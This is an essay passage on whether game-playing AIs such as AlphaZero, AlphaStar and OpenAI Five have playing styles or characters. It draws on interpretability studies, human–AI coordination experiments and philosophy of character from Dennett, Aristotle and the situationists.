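A program could choose human moves for reasons that no person would recognise, so McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They recorded the network's internal activity on positions from 100,000 human games, then fitted simple formulas, called probes, to predict each concept from that activity. The concepts included the scores that Stockfish computes and 116 others that the team defined, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

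Many probes worked well. A probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Another could usually detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the raw description of the board, which suggests that the network had computed something related to them. McGrath and colleagues point out in the published version that nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for resembling people.

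Other concepts were hard to find, particularly those involving pawns. A successful probe shows only that a concept can be predicted from the network's activity. The network may be using something that usually accompanies the concept, or may not use the information to choose moves at all. Because people chose the list of concepts, the probes could show how much human knowledge AlphaZero had acquired, but not how much else it had learned.

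The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from how many of each piece the two sides had. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights of the pieces were close to the values in beginners' books. AlphaZero therefore values pieces roughly as people do, and its famous sacrifices are exceptions.

### Opening moves

White has 20 possible first moves in chess. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely AlphaZero and people spread their choices among these moves, using entropy:

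H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each move. If all 20 moves are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits, and if a player always makes the same move, H is 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same spread:

| Player | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
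| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People's opening moves in chess became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. In the oldest recorded games, White nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by giving every move about the same probability and then dropped most of them. Much of this happened quickly, with the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rising from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps.

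The final figures overstate the variety of AlphaZero's openings. They describe the policy before search, and the policy had learned from games in which the researchers added randomness to the moves. In a match, search would narrow AlphaZero's choice of openings. The earliest human figure is rough because it rests on only 135 games.

AlphaZero reached some conclusions much faster than people did. In two of four training runs, it came to prefer the Berlin Defence, a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. People had long considered this defence slightly inferior, but Kramnik made it fashionable among top players before AlphaZero existed. A grandmaster in 2017 would therefore have found the choice normal, though a player from an earlier generation might have found it odd.

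### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked, which the earlier probes could not find. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation the search chose with others it rejected.

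The team represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that can be multiplied with the network's internal activity, z, to give a score. They required the score to be at least as high along the chosen continuation as along a rejected one:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected), at each step

Many lists satisfy this condition, so the team chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. For concepts that involve preventing something, the team reversed the inequality.

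The team applied two filters to the concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in grandmasters' games, and removed 27.1% of those remaining.

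Schut and colleagues made a rough measure of how much was new by counting the independent patterns of activity that AlphaZero's games and human games each produced in the network. In the last layer before the network splits into policy and value estimate, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The difference was about 3% in a layer of the policy part and almost zero in two layers of the value part. These counts don't measure how important the extra patterns are, but they are consistent with AlphaZero's chess mostly overlapping with human chess.

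The team then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, whom the preprint names as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
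|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The low starting score shows that AlphaZero's choices in these positions were unusual, though the team had selected the positions to be difficult. It's less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just that the answer would usually be a surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it's less likely with players this strong, who look for hidden ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The team used such a comparison when teaching the early copy of AlphaZero, which learned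 faster from positions that shared a concept than from random ones.

One puzzle illustrates how AlphaZero's play differed from a human's. A grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn advance has left Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

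Players have long known how to provoke a pawn move, and queen sacrifices are rare but familiar. Combining them so early in the game for a long-term advantage was surprising. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people learn general rules, such as developing pieces and bringing the king to safety, and that these rules limit which ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these as rules, so it may apply a familiar idea where a person would not think to look for it.

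### Traps

Schut and colleagues also argue in the preprint that because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, it chooses its moves assuming that its opponent plays optimally and sees as much as it does. Human players, by contrast, often make what they call practical decisions. In a drawn position they may complicate the game in the hope of a mistake, even if this slightly worsens their chances against perfect play. When ahead, they may choose a slightly weaker move because it is easier to follow up correctly.

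Self-play trained AlphaZero to account for the mistakes of its own copies but gave it no information about mistakes particular to people, so it had no way to set traps for human opponents.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, make a similar point about a program that has the true result of every position. It would have no basis for choosing between two drawn positions, even if a grandmaster would hold the first easily and probably lose the second. To tell them apart, the program would have to learn which positions people find difficult. Leela's odds networks learned this by training against imitations of people.

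A human attacker often picks a line partly because they expect an opponent who is short of time or nerve to handle it badly. AlphaZero's attacks could be very hard to defend against, but they involved no such judgement about its opponent, and this affects how the word "ruthless" applies to it.

### AlphaStar's strategy and its controls

Much of AlphaStar's strangeness came from how it saw and controlled the game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the first version's matches against TLO and MaNa. In all but the last match, AlphaStar did not have to move a camera. It also sent commands directly to the game instead of using a mouse and keyboard, so it could not misclick or press the wrong key.

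AlphaStar acted more slowly than MaNa in their second game, but it wasted fewer actions at its peak speed. It averaged 180 actions a minute, while MaNa averaged 270. Measured over five seconds, MaNa's peak rate was 615 a minute and AlphaStar's was 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak during a battle, when nearly every action was useful.

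Korzekwa therefore measured peak speeds during combat. In a sample of games between professionals, the peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and he doubted that any player had exceeded 450, excluding repeated clicks and orders to buildings. He found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the results and was probably why AlphaStar won, although he thought the question was harder to settle than many critics did.

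Controls can also affect strategy. The first version often fought in several places at once, which is much easier when a player can see the whole map and doesn't have to look away from one battle to manage another. The prototype that lost to MaNa seemed less willing to split its army, perhaps because it had to move a camera, though its shorter training may also have mattered. Still, a spectator might have mistaken the first version's habit for boldness when it depended on seeing the whole map.

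This explanation works less well for the final version, which had a camera and stricter speed limits. Kelazhur still found its play very unusual, so some of the strangeness must have come from its strategy or from the remaining differences in control. Its opponents on the public ladder had agreed that they might meet it, and Korzekwa reports that players tried to work out whether they had faced it and posted replays of suspected games. There is no count of how often they were right, so we can't tell how easy it was to recognise.

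### How the strangeness wears off

Miller and colleagues describe AlphaZero's style as "alien-like" but expect it to seem less alien as people adopt its ideas. They cite what they call anecdotal evidence that top players already seemed keener to advance the pawn in front of the rook, one of the habits Sadler had noticed in AlphaZero. Players had begun to use other strong neural-network programs by then, so even a careful count of pawn moves would not show how much of the change came from AlphaZero.

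There is much better evidence from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the best one found by KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available the next year.

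After 2016, players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, the team found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. For decades this move had come later and later, as expected when the number of recorded games grows.

The new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the team's index of quality. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.52 points and almost disappeared.

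Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves could not explain all of the professionals' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. They seem to have learned general ideas that they could use in new positions.

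The index measures quality by a program's judgement, so it also measures how close people came to playing like the machine. Human play had changed while AlphaGo's moves stayed the same. Mok said that playing AlphaGo had at first felt almost like playing an alien, but that he had since become used to it. "Alien" in this sense describes how a program seems to the people watching it in a particular year, so it is unlikely to be a lasting trait of the program.

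### Why a strong opponent can be a poor partner

None of these programs needed to understand people to beat them. Every two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. In one such game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who prefers heads, copies the previous round or follows a superstition.

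If self-play finds a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, human habits can't push the agent below that minimum. Self-play doesn't always find one, since training can cycle through strategies without settling, and agents for complex games only approximate it. But such a strategy gives the agent a target that doesn't depend on the opponent.

Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Suppose two cooks repeatedly meet in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to the left or to the right. They earn 10 points if they choose the same side and nothing if they collide:

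| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 10 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 10 |

Keeping left and keeping right are both conventions, equally good ways to coordinate that work only if both partners use the same one. If the partner keeps left with probability q, an agent earns 10q points on average by keeping left and 10(1 − q) by keeping right. Suppose q happens to be 0.52 when self-play starts. Keeping left then earns the agent 5.2 points on average and keeping right 4.8, so training makes it slightly more likely to keep left. The partner is a copy of the agent, so q rises too, and the advantage of keeping left grows until both always do it. If q had started at 0.48, both would have ended up keeping right.

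Either way, the copies score a perfect 10 with each other. Suppose the agent that keeps left then meets people who keep right 90% of the time. It averages 1 point, while an agent that had learned to keep right would average 9. The developers can't see this problem in the self-play score, and further self-play would only strengthen the habit.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play usually settles on one of the nine, but two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different ones. If they choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that strangers can single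 out. Other-play encourages such choices by randomly swapping the labels of interchangeable options during training, so that agents can't build conventions on them.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this problem with human players in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

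Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a network that imitated human players. An agent trained with an imitation of a person as its partner did better with that network. The experiment with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The researchers attributed the better results mainly to the agent's ability to adapt to its partner's actions.

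The self-play agents were bad partners in this kitchen even though they were rewarded for exactly what their human partners wanted, which was more soup. Human partners moved differently from the copies the agents had trained with and learned to rely on.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) found that a partner can also be unpopular without lowering the team's score. Their study, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players often mean more by a hint than its literal content, so partners depend heavily on shared conventions.

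The researchers had people play with two programs without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed human-written rules, while the other program had learned through other-play, a training method meant to avoid arbitrary conventions. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They rated it higher on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood its play, and they generally disliked the learned partner.

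Other-play removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as card colours, but it does not teach an agent what people usually mean by a hint. This may be why the learned partner could score as well as SmartBot but be harder to understand. The result also shows that people's reports of how an agent felt to play with do not always match the team's score.

### Diplomacy from scratch

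Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit often needs another player's support to succeed, so a player whom the others won't support has little chance of winning. The two-player guarantee doesn't apply, because several opponents can coordinate in ways that harm one player.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned to play Diplomacy without data from human games. Players can't talk in the no-press version, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. DORA became stronger than the best human players in a two-player variant, France against Austria. In the full seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents whose training had started from human games.

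The rules and the learning method were similar in both cases, which makes the contrast informative. Self-play was enough with one opponent, but with six it led to one of several stable ways of playing, which differed from the one that grew out of human play. An agent could therefore excel among copies of itself and still misjudge human players. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman strength in the full game.

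The usual remedy is to bring human play back into training. In a follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) penalised agents for departing too far from the play of a network that imitated people. AlphaStar's training had used a similar penalty, mainly to help the agent explore, but here the penalty also kept the agents compatible with human players. Two of the agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and finished first and third in the ratings.

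### OpenAI Five's human team-mates

OpenAI Five seems to be an exception. It trained only with copies of itself controlling the other four heroes, yet people enjoyed having it on their team. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match for The International in August 2018 but assumed the agent would need special training. The developers tried cooperative play the next spring without that training and were surprised by how well it worked.

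In the exhibition in April 2019, Sheever and Blitz played against two other commentators, with OpenAI Five's heroes on both teams. Sheever said that her computer-controlled team-mate "gave his life for me" and "believed in me", and that she did not often get that from human team-mates. OpenAI reports that other testers felt supported, learned from the program and generally had fun.

These comments are evidence of how the program felt to play with, but they don't show how well the mixed teams played. Both sides in the exhibition had the same mix of people and computer-controlled heroes, so the result can't show how a mixed team compares with other kinds. OpenAI also chose which comments to publish. A better test would compare win rates against the same opponents for teams of five people, teams of five computer-controlled heroes, and teams of one person and four computer-controlled heroes.

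Dota 2 might be easier than Hanabi for a partner like this because team-mates share their view of the map, and many useful actions, such as attacking the enemy that a team-mate is fighting, need no prior agreement. By the end of training, OpenAI Five's heroes also shared their rewards fully. Its scripts for buying and sharing items followed human custom, which would have spared its partners some surprises.

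Sheever's explanation was that the hero trusted her to know what she was doing. A simpler possibility is that the hero acted as it would have alongside another copy of itself. A copy would usually have had a good reason for moving forward, so following it would usually have helped. This habit, which leads to collisions in Overcooked, could look like loyalty in Dota 2 when a hero follows a team-mate into a bad fight.

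### Partners that learn from variety

Later researchers have looked for ways to prepare agents for human partners without large collections of human games. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that can generate billions of solvable layouts for cooperative tasks such as the kitchen game Overcooked, and trained agents on many of them with a single partner. An agent that sees a different kitchen each time can't memorise one efficient routine, so it has to learn generally useful habits, such as getting out of the way.

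These agents worked better with real people than agents from competing methods did, both in their results and in how people judged them. They did so without human data, which complicates the lesson from the 2019 experiment, in which the better partner had trained with an imitation of a person. Agents develop private routines when they train by self-play in one fixed kitchen, but can develop habits that people find easy to work with if they train across enough different kitchens.

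Hanabi remains a harder test because its hints depend so much on what partners have come to expect. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* to make progress easier to measure. They trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of human games, so that researchers can test new agents without recruiting people. They released only 3,079 of the games, so other teams have to find methods that need little human data. The 2019 Overcooked study found, though, that results with imitations of people can be clearer than results with people. A good score with the stand-ins also doesn't show that anyone would want the agent as a partner.

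## What would make a playing style a character

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a similar remark about a chess program long before Sheever said that one of OpenAI Five's heroes "believed in me". A programmer complained that a competitor's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Beginners often make this mistake, which lets the opponent gain time by attacking the queen with less valuable pieces and forcing it to retreat. The remark was useful to anyone facing the program, who could count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early.

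Dennett told the story in the 1970s in a review of a book by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought that having a belief involves having a sentence in the brain, written in an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage. Dennett argued that the habit was a real feature of the program even though nobody had written it down. It emerged from calculations about other things, and he saw no reason to expect a more direct link between people's beliefs and the workings of their minds. AlphaZero's habit of pushing a pawn to h6 is of this kind, since nobody programmed it.

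### How a program can have a habit that nobody wrote

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) explains how Dennett's program could have come to move its queen out too early. It might consider its pieces from least to most valuable, turning to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for anything else. This order seems suited to keeping the queen at home, but it could have the opposite effect if the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the later stages of the game and gave a lot of credit for aggression. Few moves are aggressive at the start, so the program would reject the moves of its lesser pieces and reach the queen much too soon.

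Alternatively, the program might try to control the centre with tactics that good opponents know how to counter, and end up in positions where only the queen can protect its knights. Its habit of bringing the queen out would then depend partly on how opponents reply. Cummins even says that getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal. Such a program might play differently against weaker opponents. AlphaZero's published chess games were all against Stockfish, so the style seen in them may also depend partly on the opponent.

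### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics. The design stance assumes a thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly.

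The intentional stance works well in chess. Without knowing anything about a program's code, we can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose a rook. Such reasoning typically narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. The stance works badly when a machine malfunctions. If a bug produced Deep Blue's rook move in 1997, the program's goals can't explain it.

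Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have beliefs. The main objection is that useful predictions don't show that a thing has any beliefs or desires. Dennett illustrates the problem with a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the supposed beliefs add nothing. With a chess program, however, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

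As a harder case, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles, and so would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss patterns in what people do. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all of which have the same effect on the market. Only an observer who sees these movements as ways of placing the same order knows what they have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

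Cummins would not credit the chess program with a belief about its queen even if its code contained an instruction to bring the queen out early. The programmer would have believed this was a good idea, but the program would merely carry it out, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For Cummins, a belief has to be represented in the system, available as a premise in reasoning, and open to revision in response to evidence. A chess program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these requirements than the rules it follows do.

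Dennett doesn't require each belief to match a separate item inside the system. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, he writes that nobody, not even Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds good moves, so there was not yet any evidence that its methods were very different from Deep Blue's.

Both philosophers can agree that the program has a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way whenever certain conditions hold. They disagree about whether it also has an attitude. Dennett makes a good case that such dispositions are real and that observers can discover them. His case for attitudes is weaker. Many people would say that a player has an opinion about bringing out the queen only if it does so for a reason and could be talked out of it, and successful prediction doesn't show whether it meets those conditions.

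Dennett accepts that systems differ greatly in degree. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold could just as well be about the water level in a tank, if someone connected the device to different equipment. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the fewer things its internal states could be about. A program that only receives chess positions and produces chess moves has few such ways, so it is hard to say what a word like "courage", which we normally use about danger and loss, would refer to in its case.

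### Measuring a style

We can study style without settling whether programs have beliefs. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, says that a playing style exists if we can observe structured, consistent differences between the decisions of different agents under comparable conditions. The basic comparison is between their policies. If π₁(a | o) is the probability that one player chooses action a after observing situation o, and π₂(a | o) is the other player's probability, then the evidence for a difference in style is that

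π₁(a | o) ≠ π₂(a | o) for at least one o and a

Almost any two players would meet this condition, since their probabilities are rarely exactly equal. Lin therefore also defines a distance between patterns of behaviour and treats two patterns as similar if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

Lin thinks of style as reflecting an agent's beliefs and preferences, so a difference in policy is only indirect evidence of a difference in style. Agents with the same goal can end up with different policies through accidents of training. Players with very different preferences will also make the same move if it is the only one that avoids losing. The most informative comparisons therefore use positions with more than one reasonable move. Similar results don't rule out different styles either, since two players with equal ratings may differ in how much risk they take.

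Dennett (1991) suggests in *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in some data if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" is shorter than the full list, unless there are so many exceptions that the pattern disappears.

The same idea works for chess. Suppose that strong players push a pawn to h6 in 10 per cent of the positions where it makes sense, while one particular player does so in 40 per cent. Knowing this lets us record that player's choices more briefly. The average saving per position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that also kept AlphaStar close to human play:

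0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.45 bits

If it takes 30 bits to describe the habit, the description pays for itself after about 67 such positions.

Dennett also points out that two people can see different patterns in the same data and both be right, as long as each pattern helps them predict. Hassabis, who finds AlphaZero's style alien, and Sadler, who finds it human, may both be right in this way.

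He expects systems that design themselves to settle into useful rules that nobody has stated, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. This describes self-play well. But the shape of a wing reflects the properties of air more than those of the individual bird, much as Kasparov thought AlphaZero's style reflected the truth about chess.

### Two ideas of character

On a thin account, a character is any stable set of dispositions that distinguishes its owner from others. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, sketched thirty human types in his *Characters*, and we recognise them mostly by what they do. If a weasel crosses the superstitious man's path, he won't go on until someone else has passed or he has thrown three stones across the road.

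No description of a playing style is complete. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel treats beliefs as clusters of dispositions that nobody could list in full, and suggests that personality traits may be similar. We know roughly how a smart person tends to think and act, but we can't write out every case. Likewise, "aggressive" in chess covers pawn moves to h6 and piece sacrifices, but also moves that no one has played yet.

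A great many things have character on the thin account. A car that starts only on the third attempt in wet weather qualifies, because that disposition sets it apart from other cars. The hobbyists' chess programs whose "quirks and personalities" Tord Romstad expected to miss would easily qualify too.

Under the stricter standard in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, an act shows a virtue such as generosity only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and does so from a firm and settled state. Aristotle also says that choices reveal character better than actions do. By "choice" he means the outcome of deliberation, so he thinks children and animals can act voluntarily but can't choose in this sense.

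Aristotle also separates character from skill. A craft is judged by the quality of its product, so a sacrifice that wins by force is an equally good move whoever plays it and for whatever reason. Character also depends on motive, so a gift made for publicity doesn't show that the giver is generous, even if it does as much good as any other. Playing strength is therefore not part of a player's character, though what the player cares about might be.

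The same account covers vices. A ruthless person understands that others will suffer and doesn't treat this as a reason to stop. Someone who behaves in exactly the same way but has no idea that anyone will suffer isn't ruthless. Someone who acts for reasons may also behave differently in different situations. A brave soldier retreats when holding the position would achieve nothing, without being any less brave.

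### Whether people have the traits we give them

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that even people have characters of this kind. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that we routinely explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better, and that ordinary character traits may not exist. John Doris took a milder view in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that people do have stable traits, but very narrow ones. Someone may be reliably brave when sailing with friends in rough weather without being brave in general.

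In one of the experiments they rely on, John Darley and Daniel Batson in 1973 sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. There were only 40 students, but older and much larger studies support the same conclusion. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. The average correlation between a child's honesty in one kind of test and another was only 0.23, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no connection.

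Psychologists who defend traits reply that single acts are a poor measure. If r is the correlation between two single tests, the correlation between the averages of two sets of k tests is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and ten tests in each set, this comes to 0.75. So a person's average can be quite stable even when one act is a poor guide to another. This supports the idea of traits as averages, but Doris can still object that we can't predict from a stable average what someone will do in a particular situation.

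Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) observed children at a summer camp and found that some were aggressive when adults warned them but not when other children teased them, while others showed the opposite pattern. Two children could be equally aggressive on average and still differ in a stable way. Their traits were real, but a description of those traits has to include the situations in which they appear.

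Philosophers sympathetic to Aristotle have a different reply. Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments test for isolated, stereotyped behaviour, whereas a virtue concerns how a person's reasons fit together. A seminary student who hurried past may have been trying not to let down the people waiting. The objection is fair, but it makes character much harder to detect, because we have to know how the person saw the situation.

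A game-playing program shouldn't have to meet a standard of consistency that most people fail. But situationism is a reason to avoid broad words when the evidence is narrow. There may be good evidence that a program often attacks the king when the centre is closed, but not enough to call it "aggressive".

### Style as the expression of a personality

Philosophers of art have also asked how a person's style relates to the person. Richard Wollheim, in *Pictorial Style* (1979), separates general styles, such as those of a school or period, from the individual style of one painter. Historians define general styles for their own purposes and can redraw the boundaries. In his view, an individual style is psychologically real because the painter has acquired it and it helps explain why the pictures look as they do.

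Jenefer Robinson makes a similar case about writers in *Style and Personality in the Literary Work* (1985). She regards style as a way of doing things, such as describing people or commenting on events, that expresses the writer's attitudes and qualities of mind. A feature of the writing belongs to the style only if it helps express them.

If Robinson is right, we can identify someone without learning anything about their style. In the nineteenth century, the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli worked out who had painted disputed pictures by looking at ears and fingernails, which each painter tended to paint the same way every time. Such details can be excellent evidence of who painted a picture without being evidence of the painter's outlook. A chess player who always recaptures with the left-hand pawn, when either pawn would do, might be just as easy to identify.

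Robinson also allows that the personality in a book may belong to an implied author, the kind of person who seems to have written it, who may be quite unlike the real writer. A timid person, for example, can write a swaggering novel. Similarly, spectators may reasonably find a bold player in AlphaZero's games without claiming that the program itself is bold. Remarks like Kasparov's would then describe the games accurately, whether or not they also describe the program.

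### Five tests

These accounts suggest five tests for whether a playing style amounts to a character:

1. **The pattern recurs.** It appears often enough to rule out coincidence, a bug or a flattering selection of games.
2. **It holds under changed conditions.** The player keeps the habit against new opponents and in unfamiliar positions, or changes it in a way that we can state and predict.
3. **The objective doesn't force it.** The player had another choice that was just as good, so the habit is more than a sign of strength.
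4. **It reflects something the agent weighs as a reason.** The consideration has some influence on what the agent decides, and stronger considerations can outweigh it.
5. **It extends beyond one activity.** A bold chess player is also bold in other parts of life.

A playing style is a character in the thin sense if it recurs, persists when conditions change and isn't forced by the objective. Aristotle's account also requires the player to act for reasons. Traits differ in how wide a range of situations they appear in, and if Doris is right, many human traits are narrow.

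The test about reasons needs the most care. Lin's model represents an agent as choosing whatever leads to the future it prefers, but we can describe almost any behaviour this way by inventing suitable preferences, as Dennett did for the lectern. We would have better evidence that an agent acts on a particular consideration if we changed that consideration and the agent's choice changed as expected. For example, a player who attacks because long endgames are tiring should attack less after a good rest.

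### Trying the tests on human players

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that human chess styles recur. The researchers trained a neural network on 63.7 million games by 16,181 Lichess players. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training made the lists for one player's games more similar and the lists for different players less similar. To identify a player, the researchers averaged the lists for 100 unlabelled games and looked for the closest match among averages for known players, each based on 100 other games.

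They also tried a much simpler method, which compares only five of a player's moves from each game:

| Players to identify | Candidates | Part of the game | Network | Five moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | From about move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 players | 41,184 | From about move 15 | 54% | 8% |
| 408 high-ranked players | 2,157 | From about move 15 | 31% | 4% |

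With 2,844 candidates, a random guess would almost never be right, so these players clearly have recurring habits. The network did even better, at 93 per cent, when the researchers used only players rated close to 1900, so it isn't just detecting how strong they are. The first five moves are almost enough to identify a player, but people memorise openings, so those moves don't show much about how a player thinks. The 86 per cent is more interesting because by move 15 most players have to think for themselves.

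The results give less support to the idea that a style persists when conditions change. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split each player's games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two groups were as far apart as the games of two different people. Much of this may come from the positions, since the two openings lead to different kinds of game and the network wasn't trained to disregard that difference. A player could still have the same attitude to risk in both, but a habit that identifies someone in one opening may do little to identify them in another.

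Identifying players also does not show that they had equally good alternatives. Amateurs make many mistakes, and someone who keeps overlooking the same kind of threat is easy to recognise even if they don't prefer to overlook it. This may be one reason high-ranked players were harder to identify, although the network had also learned only from weaker players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that it may not capture the more complex styles of top players well.

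Mikhail Tal, world champion in 1960–61, illustrates how the other tests might apply to one person. He was famous for sacrifices that were very hard to answer during a game, though some of them failed under later analysis. He played this way for years against many opponents. But in 1973 and 1974, when his play had generally become more solid, he went 95 games in a row without losing. On a strict reading, his early style didn't survive changed conditions. But if he had simply become better at judging risks, his tastes may have stayed much the same.

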